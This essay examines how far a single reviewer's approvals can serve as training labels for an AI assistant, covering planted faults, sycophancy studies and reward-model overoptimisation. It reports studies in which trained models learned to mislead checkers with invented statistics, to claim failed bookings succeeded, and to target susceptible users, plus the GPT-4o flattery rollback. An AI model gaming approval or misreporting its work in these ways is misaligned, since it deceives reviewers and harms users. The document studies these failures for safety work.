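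Planted faults have to resemble real ones, because people miss subtle problems more often than blatant ones. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants fixed it in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. So asking the editor how sure she is can't replace planting faults.

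It seems fair to tell the reviewer that some items are tests. She may then read more carefully, which would improve the labels, but the measured catch rate would apply only while she expects tests.

### Which metrics expose the problem?

Planted items are also useful for testing the reward model, because the team knows the right answers. The next table compares a model that always predicts "approve" with one that flags 18 of the 20 harmful actions, along with 20 harmless ones. We assume that the editor's 27 milder rejections have nothing to do with harm.

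| | Accuracy on the editor's labels | Balanced accuracy on the editor's labels | Balanced accuracy on actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "approve" | 97% | 50% | 50% |
| Flags 18 of 20 harmful actions | 94% | 55% | 94% |

The useless model looks better by plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on approvals and rejections, ranks the good model above the useless one but scores it barely above chance. Pairwise accuracy also understates how good a model is. A model that ranked every harmful action below every harmless one would rank an action the reviewer approved above one she rejected in only about 54% of pairs.

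A model can still learn the right ranking from labels with this kind of noise. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) cites a proof that training for balanced accuracy or for AUC, which is pairwise accuracy between two classes, has the same best solution with corrupted labels as with clean ones, provided that the mistakes are random within each class and the amount of data is unlimited. The editor's log has only three harmful actions among its rejections, which is far too little data to rely on this result.

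### Accepting first and checking later

Some approvals only mean that the person intends to look more closely. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied 21 programmers using GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as they typed. After each session, participants watched a recording of their screen and labelled what they had been doing. They often accepted a suggestion before fully checking it, planning to check it afterwards. Some did this to see the code with syntax colouring, and others to see where a half-finished suggestion was going. The chance that they then edited an accepted suggestion was 53% if they had put off checking it and 18% if they had checked it first.

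Developers sometimes discard code within minutes of accepting it. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) followed 5,831 suggestions that 1,141 developers had accepted. Within 15 minutes, developers had abandoned 31% of them, and 21% of first edits removed the suggestion. Liang and colleagues built the dataset by searching for edits, so these shares may be lower for accepted code in general.

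For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit, a saved version of the project. The share was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, and 55.9% where the person wrote some of it. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher figure could mean that the agent's code was better or that users checked it less. Whether code was committed therefore has the same weakness as approval as evidence of a reviewer's judgement, because people can commit code without reading it.

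Programmers also change generated code after committing it. In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026), participants eventually changed 74% of the generated code they had committed, after about 15 days on average. But programmers change human-written code as well. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines in 215 open-source projects and found that agents' code was not changed sooner than human code in the same projects.

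Whether agents' code lasts longer than human code can also depend on how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports 88 versions of the comparison. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. Devin works more independently, and its code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when the analysis treated every line as independent. That number fell to three when the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together.

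A team shouldn't count an approval as a mistake just because someone changed the output a month later. The project's needs may have changed, or the reviewer may have approved it carefully and regretted it later. A deletion within minutes of approval is better evidence that the reviewer hadn't finished deciding. If the output can still be edited after approval, the team can wait a short time before recording the label. This doesn't work for emails that go out as soon as the reviewer approves them.

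### Are edits and rejections better evidence?

An approval takes one click and is the quickest way to clear a queue, so a reviewer can give one without reading the draft. An edit takes effort and shows that the reviewer read at least part of the draft, so it makes sense to trust it more than an approval given in two seconds.

But because edits take effort, they are also rarer. A busy reviewer will let a clumsy sentence through to save a minute, so her edits miss some small faults. Edits don't always correct faults, either. Liang and colleagues used a language model to classify the edits in their data, and 10% were customisation, such as renaming a variable or changing the text that a program prints. Another 56% changed what the code did, which could be a correction or just the next step in the developer's work.

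Rejections are ambiguous in a different way. Salerno and colleagues note that a user who denies an action may be objecting to that action alone or to the whole approach. After one of their interviewees refused several requests, the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits.

A team can give more weight to approvals of drafts the editor probably read. If it trained only on her edits and rejections, it would lose the examples of what she likes. The time she spent on a draft is an obvious clue to whether she read it. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Participants also rated their own thoroughness, and 16 people who caught one defect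 and missed another rated themselves an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they caught it. The team could occasionally ask the editor a one-click question about how closely she had read a draft, and compare her answers with her usual ones.

The time since a draft arrived is a misleading measure of how long the reviewer spent on it, so the team should measure how long she had it open. The reviewers Yu and colleagues studied took a median of 3.9 hours to respond in their earlier reviews and 13.5 hours in their later ones, but they wrote fewer comments in the later reviews. The changes had probably waited longer in the queue.

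### Quick approval of routine work

Approving routine work quickly is often reasonable. Suppose the editor needs 30 seconds to read an action carefully, and would catch every harmful action that way. Reading all 1,000 would take more than eight hours and stop 17 more harmful actions, or about one per half hour. That is worthwhile if a typical mistake takes more than half an hour to put right. Careful reading is therefore worthwhile for actions involving contributors' bank details, but not for filing attachments.

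Many people say they save their attention for high-stakes actions. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. But Anthropic's testers approved clearly dangerous commands, and Wu and colleagues found that developers of safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than other developers did for six of seven action types. Those developers may have trusted other safeguards, but they don't seem to be saving their attention for the highest-stakes actions.

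Even a sensible quick approval is evidence only about the type of action. If the editor approves every calendar invitation unread because wrong ones are easy to cancel, her approvals show that she trusts the assistant with invitations, but not whether a particular invitation has the right date. It would be better for her to say once that invitations don't need review. The software could then record them as "not reviewed", and the team could leave them out of the training data.

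Seeing fewer prompts won't necessarily make the editor read each one more carefully. In another part of Yan's study, 35 people first set rules for which kinds of action the assistant could always take, never take or had to ask about. They saw about 11 prompts on average, compared with 18 for people who had to review every action. But they let through 60% of the actions that went beyond the task, while the other group let through 40%. They had approved nine tenths of these actions when prompted. The team should therefore keep planting test items among whatever the editor still reviews.

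## Where do approvals differ from endorsement after the output has been used?

The editor can read every word of a draft and still later regret approving it, as she did with the email that promised a freelance writer "Friday" without giving a date.

Suppose a reviewer approves 600 drafts and would withdraw 60 of those approvals after seeing the results of using the drafts. A reward model that predicts her approvals perfectly will score those 60 drafts as highly as similar drafts that turned out well.

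The reviewer withdraws some approvals for reasons unrelated to consequences, because she also changes her mind about identical drafts. To measure the effect of learning the consequences, the team could take 200 emails that she approved and sent, then show her 100 on their own and the other 100 with the replies and what happened next. Suppose she would no longer approve 8 of the first group and 20 of the second. Learning the consequences would then account for 12 of the 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

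### Three ways to measure endorsement

The most direct method is to ask the reviewer again once she knows the consequences. Its main weakness is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when luck affected that result. If a writer falls ill and misses the deadline, the reviewer may blame a clear email, while a careless email that happened to work will look fine to her. Luck averages out over many similar emails, but a single outcome shows very little. The reviewer also never learns of some consequences, such as when a contributor who finds her emails cold stops pitching without saying why.

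The team can instead give her more information or more time and ask again. It could show her the production calendar or a guess at how the recipient will read the email. This is faster than waiting for real consequences and also works for rejected drafts, which have none. But whoever picks the information can steer the answer. If the team shows her only things that could go wrong, she will withdraw too many approvals. And if she had no settled view of a draft, thinking about it for longer may just produce another unsettled view.

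A third option is to watch whether people keep the output, change it or undo it. This takes none of the editor's time. She can't unsend an email, but a message two days later saying "Sorry, I meant Friday the 12th" is close to an undo, and the team can search for such corrections. But people keep bad work when they never look at it again or when undoing it takes too much effort, and they also change good work when their needs change.

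### What happens to approved code

Programmers leave the best record of what happens to approved work, because version control logs every later change. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), 54.9% of the AI agents' merged pull requests (code changes that projects accepted) went in as first submitted.

*Will It Survive?* followed merged code for at least five months. In the average pull request, later commits had changed or deleted 24.1% of the lines written by agents that people supervise, 38.0% of those written by Devin, a more independent agent, and 34.5% of those written by humans. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code and 32.5% of those that changed human code. If bug fixes account for a similar share of the changed or deleted lines, they affected roughly 9% of the supervised agents' lines and 14% of Devin's.

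Those are very rough estimates of how often people regret a merge. A one-character correction counts as a change, and the person who makes it may not be the one who approved the code. On the other hand, faulty code that nobody runs can go unchanged for years.

Half of the changed lines had lasted about 40 days or more, so a team that checked after two weeks would miss most of the changes. According to *Will It Survive?*, the software analytics company GitClear found that the share of lines that programmers revert or update within two weeks rose as AI coding assistants spread. This trend is industry-wide, so it doesn't show that the assistants wrote the code that people reverted.

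It is also hard to tell why someone changed a line. Rahman and colleagues compared automatic methods of classifying the reasons with labels people assigned by hand. Language models agreed with the human labels about as well as two people agree with each other (kappa of 0.69 to 0.72), but keyword rules reached only 0.38. Under the keyword rules, developers also appeared to change Devin's code for different reasons than human code, but the human labels didn't confirm this. Xia and Miller had earlier found that developers replace agents' code about as often as human code but fix defects in it more often. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, the result about defects depended on how they classified the reasons.

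An explicit reversal is therefore much better evidence of regret than an ordinary change. For other changes, someone has to read a sample and judge why people made them.

### Ratings before and after people act

A study of chatbot conversations comes closer to the editor's situation, because many of the users were sending messages that an AI system had written for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations with what they call disempowerment potential, meaning those that could lead people to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that wasn't really theirs, or act against their own values.

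One Claude model screened out conversations where the issue didn't arise, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds. Failing to correct a wrong statistic counts as mild potential for false beliefs, and confirming a delusion counts as severe. For actions, asking "should I send this now?" is mild, and handing over many decisions in different areas of life is severe. More than 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's grade, which is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale.

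Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. They found them in 0.048% of conversations for false beliefs and 0.018% for actions. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always tell it.

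To see what users thought of these conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the share across all rated conversations:

| Kind of harm | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
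| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The cases involving actions look a lot like the editor's regretted approvals. Users sent Claude's drafts to partners, former partners and relatives, then came back with comments such as "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me".

However, the table's two columns cover different sets of conversations, so it doesn't show the same people changing their ratings. Each rating also applies to a whole conversation. The method partly explains the low ratings for value judgements and actions, because Sharma and colleagues often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and a user who has just expressed regret will probably not give a thumbs-up. People who acted on the chatbot's advice and were happy with the result wouldn't appear in that column. The study is good evidence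 that some people come to regret outputs they had accepted, but it can't be used to estimate what share of approvals people would withdraw.

The exception in the first row is more surprising. Some users came to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of them. Conversations of this kind still got more thumbs-up ratings than average, and most of these users kept believing the theories. Many would presumably have approved again if asked after the consequences. A later approval is therefore good evidence of endorsement only if the person accurately understands what happened.

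Acting on an output doesn't prove that it was good for the person either. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI system for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. According to Sharma and colleagues, that study found no discernible long-term benefit to the participants' well-being.

A careful reviewer's approval can differ from her later endorsement because she can't see the consequences yet, because the output has influenced her judgement, or because the consequences fall on someone else. Asking her again later mainly helps with consequences she couldn't see.

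### Consequences the reviewer can't see yet

Someone who rates advice before acting on it is partly rating a forecast, as Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue. An adviser can raise the rating by giving better advice or by making the person more optimistic. Take a shopper who asks a chatbot about a television. In simplified form, the shopper's rating before the purchase arrives depends on:

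$$V_{\text{before}} = \sum_o P_{\text{shopper}}(o \mid \text{conversation})\; U(o)$$

Here $U(o)$ is how good the outcome $o$ would be for the shopper, and $P_{\text{shopper}}$ is how likely the shopper thinks it is after the conversation. Once the television has arrived, the average rating depends on what really happens:

$$V_{\text{after}} = \sum_o P_{\text{world}}(o \mid \text{purchase})\; U(o)$$

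After delivery, a shopper's conversation with a chatbot matters only through what they bought. Suppose a shopper values a television at 1 if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't, and only 20% of the sets in the shop have it. A chatbot falsely says that a particular set has 8K, and the shopper is 90% convinced and buys it. The shopper's expected value before delivery is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the average value afterwards is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. With an honest chatbot, the shopper buys nothing and the value is 0 both times. The false claim therefore gets better feedback than honesty before delivery but worse feedback afterwards.

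Real consequences can take months and can hurt people, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model predicts what would happen after the user's decision, and the evaluator sees this prediction before giving feedback. They argue that the method helps even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the chatbot's statements can't change the simulated result of a given purchase.

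This seems too optimistic, because the chatbot can still influence which purchase the shopper makes. If the simulation wrongly assumed that 60% of the sets had 8K, buying one would appear to be worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the false claim would still do better than honesty. The simulation has to be right about which decisions turn out well, even if it is imperfect in other ways.

Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on feedback given straight after the conversation and another on feedback given after simulated consequences, then tested the two on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked a chatbot about three products, and decided whether to buy one. They rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product.

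| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Objective value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

The objective value was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

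The two chatbots' initial ratings differed by only 0.05 points, well within the margin of error of about 0.3. A team that collected only those ratings would have thought the chatbots equally good. For the first chatbot, people's initial ratings did not correlate significantly with how good their decisions were.

The experiment shows that immediate approval can miss a large difference in quality, but it probably makes hindsight look more reliable than it is in real life. Participants learned straight away whether the product met a requirement they had been given, so most of those whose purchase failed would naturally lower their rating. They didn't spend their own money or live with the television for a year. The training feedback also came from a language model, not people.

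Simulated consequences could help the editor too. Before she approves the email about the deadline, a language model could write the freelancer's likely reply. If it wrote "Great, I'll send it on the 19th", she would spot the misunderstanding. But a language model may not misread "Friday" the way a busy freelancer does. The simulation also has to use the email itself, whereas the one in the shopping experiment can ignore the conversation and use only the product. A persuasive draft could therefore distort the simulation as well as mislead the editor.

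### Outputs that influence the judgement

An output can also change how the reviewer judges it, most clearly by flattering them. AI researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or praises people whether or not they are right.

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students each repaired two faulty machine-learning programs, using a different chatbot for each program. One chatbot endorsed the students' mistaken ideas about what was wrong, and the other corrected them. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot but only 5% with the flattering one, which was not significantly above zero. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference.

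The students could see some of the consequences by checking their program's scores as they worked, but they didn't connect them with the chatbot's advice. The experiment had only 24 participants, too few to rule out a modest difference in ratings, and it used chatbots designed to behave very differently. Still, it suggests that a reviewer who shares a draft's mistake can keep approving of it even while the results are poor.

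Many people also like being agreed with. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and 54.6% chose the flattering one as the system they would most like to continue with. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that its advice was the most useful.

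In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), the most accurate version of a chatbot also got the lowest ratings. Naveed and Fain gave one language model different instructions and tested it with a simulated user who kept pushing wrong answers. The model ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time when instructed to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when instructed to flatter. In a separate study, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the version without special instructions.

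The policy questions had no correct answer, and the accuracy-first version may have seemed cold or argumentative, so this result doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. Another 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on emails they were writing, a task closer to the editor's work. The quality of their final emails, as graded by a language model, didn't differ significantly between versions.

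*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) offers more reassuring evidence. The researchers gave 1,500 people a range of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. An ordinary chatbot made more arguments for what each person was already inclined to do, but talking to it still slightly improved accuracy on questions with a correct answer. When the researchers made the chatbot more flattering, people found it less useful and less enjoyable.

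These results are consistent if people like a moderate amount of agreement and dislike obvious flattery. Naveed and Fain's participants didn't rate the deliberately flattering versions higher than the ordinary one either. On a team with one reviewer, the editor will probably reject a draft that praises her absurdly. The greater risk is a draft that subtly confirms what she already thinks. If she believes that a contributor is unreliable, she may approve a stern reply to him without checking whether he missed the deadline.

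If the reviewer still believes a false claim in the draft, asking her again won't reveal the error. The team needs evidence from outside the draft, such as the contributor's actual delivery dates. It can also ask for her view before she sees the draft. If she says she would give the contributor another week, then approves a draft that refuses it, the draft may have changed her mind, for better or worse.

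### Consequences for someone else

The person who approves an output is often not the person it affects. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this in personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering AI system or one more willing to question them. Those who got flattery rated the responses about 9% higher in quality. They were also 25% more convinced they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in a second experiment, in which 804 people read about invented conflicts.

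The other person in the conflict never rated the advice. Asking the user again would probably not help much, because the conversation had made the user more certain of being right. But Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do right after the conversation, and some may have apologised a week later anyway.

The editor's approval can differ from her later endorsement when the output affects someone else in a way she would care about if she knew. Suppose a rejection letter she approved is so vague that the writer spends a month on a pointless revision. If she would be sorry to hear this, a short survey of contributors would help her give a better label. If she wouldn't mind, her endorsement is still "approve", and a reward model that predicts it models her correctly. The company may still want to protect its contributors, but it would then have to collect their judgements as well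 as hers.

### Where the gap should be small

An approval should be close to an endorsement when the draft already shows everything that will matter later. The editor can see whether a headline fits the space, whether a caption follows house style, and whether a summary matches an article she wrote herself. Later events are unlikely to change her mind about these. The two should also be close for things only she will use, such as notes for her own meeting, provided she knows the subject well enough to spot mistakes.

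Quick tests can make other tasks safer. A programmer who runs good tests before approving code sees some of the failures that would otherwise appear after the merge. Code is still risky when the reviewer doesn't understand it, as Bo and colleagues found with students.

Approval and later endorsement probably differ more when an output makes a promise, gives advice or deals with a relationship. In Sharma and colleagues' data, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. These figures measure the potential for harm, not how often people withdraw approval, but they are a reason to check outputs about relationships and lifestyle first.

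The editor's inbox contains both sorts of task. A note thanking a photographer for sending an invoice needs little follow-up, while an email about money, deadlines or a complaint should be reviewed again once the outcome is known. If the team can revisit only 100 sent emails a quarter, it could pick 80 from the riskier group and 20 at random from the rest, then weight the results to estimate the overall rate. The team should store her later judgement alongside the original label rather than overwrite it, because the later judgement takes the outcome into account.

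Sometimes a few approvals that the reviewer later regrets share a simple cause. If five of the approved outputs mentioned a deadline without giving the date, the software can highlight missing dates before she decides. She can then catch the problem during review, and the reward model can learn to penalise it from her ordinary labels.

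## What happens when a system is trained to win one reviewer's approval?

A reward model that predicts the editor's past decisions well can still choose bad drafts, because picking the draft with the highest score favours drafts that the model overrates. Suppose 2% of the assistant's drafts invent a promise, such as payment within a week, and the reward model gives these drafts its top scores because they sound helpful. On a random sample of drafts, these errors lower the model's accuracy by at most two percentage points. But if the assistant writes 10 drafts of each email and the software sends the one with the highest score, 18% of the emails it sends will contain an invented promise. With 100 drafts per email, the share rises to 87%.

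Training the policy on the scores has a similar effect, since each round makes invented promises more common. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the reward model's score keeps rising while the reviewer's own opinion of the outputs falls.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of a person. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, optimised against the smaller models' scores, and scored the results with the gold model.

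They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This is zero if the two policies write every text with the same probability, and it grows as the new policy favours texts that the old one rarely wrote. Picking the best of $n$ drafts gives a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the true reward from best-of-$n$ selection followed a simple curve:

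$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the reward model's errors eat into it. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the true reward peaks at $d = 2.5$, where it is 1.25, and is back to zero at $d = 5$. There, the chosen draft is no better on average than one picked at random. A less accurate reward model might have a $\beta$ of 0.5:

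| Drafts to choose from | $d$ | True reward, $\beta = 0.2$ | True reward, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | −0.52 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −1.84 |

With the better model, choosing among ten drafts already gives 72% of the maximum improvement, and it would take about 200 billion drafts for the improvement to fall back to zero. With the worse model, the improvement peaks at about six drafts and is gone by 150. The team can't tell from the reward model's scores which case it is in, so the editor has to judge some of the chosen drafts.

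Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then held for up to 60,000, which is good evidence for its shape. For reinforcement learning they found a slightly different curve, $R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. Reinforcement learning also moves a policy much further from its starting point than selection does. Penalising that distance worked like stopping early and gave no higher true reward at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

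Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the true reward and reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences.

Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall by themselves. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. For a draft that scores $s$ points above average, the expected true quality above average is:

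$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, a draft that scores 3 points above average is really only 1.5 points better, but a higher score still means a better draft. The true reward can fall only if some errors grow as scores rise, for instance because the policy has started to write kinds of text that were not in the reward model's training data.

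### How much optimisation can a small log support?

Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and that going over the same data four times didn't help. The editor's log has 250 edit pairs. The threshold probably doesn't apply directly to a team that starts from a pretrained general reward model, since that model already does better than chance, but the finding is a reason not to optimise hard against a model trained on her log alone.

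Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. In their simplified model, the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all possible responses is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can improve the average true reward by more than:

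$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. If $p$ is 1%, 250 comparisons support a divergence of about 1.8, which is like picking the best of 15 drafts. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by about half. These numbers are rough because $p$ is a guess, but the returns from extra labels diminish quickly because of the logarithm.

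Their experiments fit this well. A reward model with 70 billion parameters provided between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the best achievable true reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. The trend held when random noise made a third of the labels wrong, but for the smallest reward models $\log M$ fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues also increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the model with 600 comparisons was trained on only two prompts. The editor's log covers 1,000 different emails, so it may support more optimisation than the same number of labels did in these experiments.

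### One reviewer's blind spots

All these experiments treat the labels as correct apart from random noise. A real reviewer also makes systematic mistakes, and the policy can learn to exploit them even if the reward model predicts her judgments perfectly.

Suppose reviewers judging a certain type of draft make an error they all share, a personal error and random slips. If $m$ reviewers each label $n$ such drafts, the expected squared error of the average label is:

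$$\sigma^2_{\text{shared}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{personal}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{slips}}}{mn}$$

With one reviewer, more labels shrink only the last term. Adding nine reviewers would also cut the personal term to a tenth, but no number of reviewers removes the shared term. If the editor never notices a missing date but most of her colleagues do, pooling their labels teaches the assistant to include dates. Pooling doesn't correct an assumption that everyone at the magazine shares, such as that a confident reply must be correct.

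### More approval, but few more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval makes wrong answers more convincing to people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method of training a policy against a reward model. One task was to answer questions about long passages and argue for the answer, and the other was to write short programs. 35 people checked answers the model gave before and after training, with three minutes for each, and 10 students checked its programs from before and after training, with ten minutes for each.

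| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training, the language model backed wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the few simple tests that checkers wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on those it wrote before training, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

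The question-answering results are much weaker evidence than they look. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model received no passage at all. The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't have distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer language model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

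They reran only that setting and didn't repeat the human study. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but nobody has shown that this explains the programming result. The remaining evidence supports a narrower claim than the original, that training for approval can produce persuasion when neither the policy nor the reward model has access to the facts. An email assistant that can't read the production calendar is in this position.

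### Different treatment for susceptible users

A policy can exploit reviewers who are gullible only some of the time. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used repeated rounds of KTO, the method for unpaired labels. In one scenario, users asked for help with a booking, but the tool returned an error they couldn't see. Admitting the error earned bad ratings, so the chatbot learned to claim the booking had gone through.

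In another scenario, users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most rated sensible advice highly, but some, whose descriptions suggested they were easily led, rated encouragement highly. Even when these were only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect this behaviour.

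The fixes worked only partly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking.

Language models played all the users, so the study doesn't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. It does show that a policy can learn to recognise which users are susceptible if its input contains the signs. A policy trained on one reviewer could similarly learn to recognise when she is susceptible. The editor may check emails about articles closely but approve anything technical in emails about printing contracts. An assistant trained on her approvals could then become careless only in emails about printing, and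 her overall approval rate would hardly change.

Williams and colleagues also explain why training on a single person's feedback could be worse. A language model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Williams and colleagues expect a model trained separately for each user to exploit individual weaknesses more. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

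### The GPT-4o rollback

Approval data caused problems in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had found these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment and had changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

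The checks before launch also relied heavily on approval. The standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and decided to launch based on the positive results. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

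The ratings came from many users, so this was a shared error that pooling couldn't remove. A team that trains on one reviewer's approvals and then asks the same reviewer whether the result is better would repeat the mistake on a smaller scale, because flattery that earned her approval in training would earn it again in the test. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery and to block a launch if experts have doubts, even when the user data look good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and that OpenAI would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

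### Fresh labels in every round

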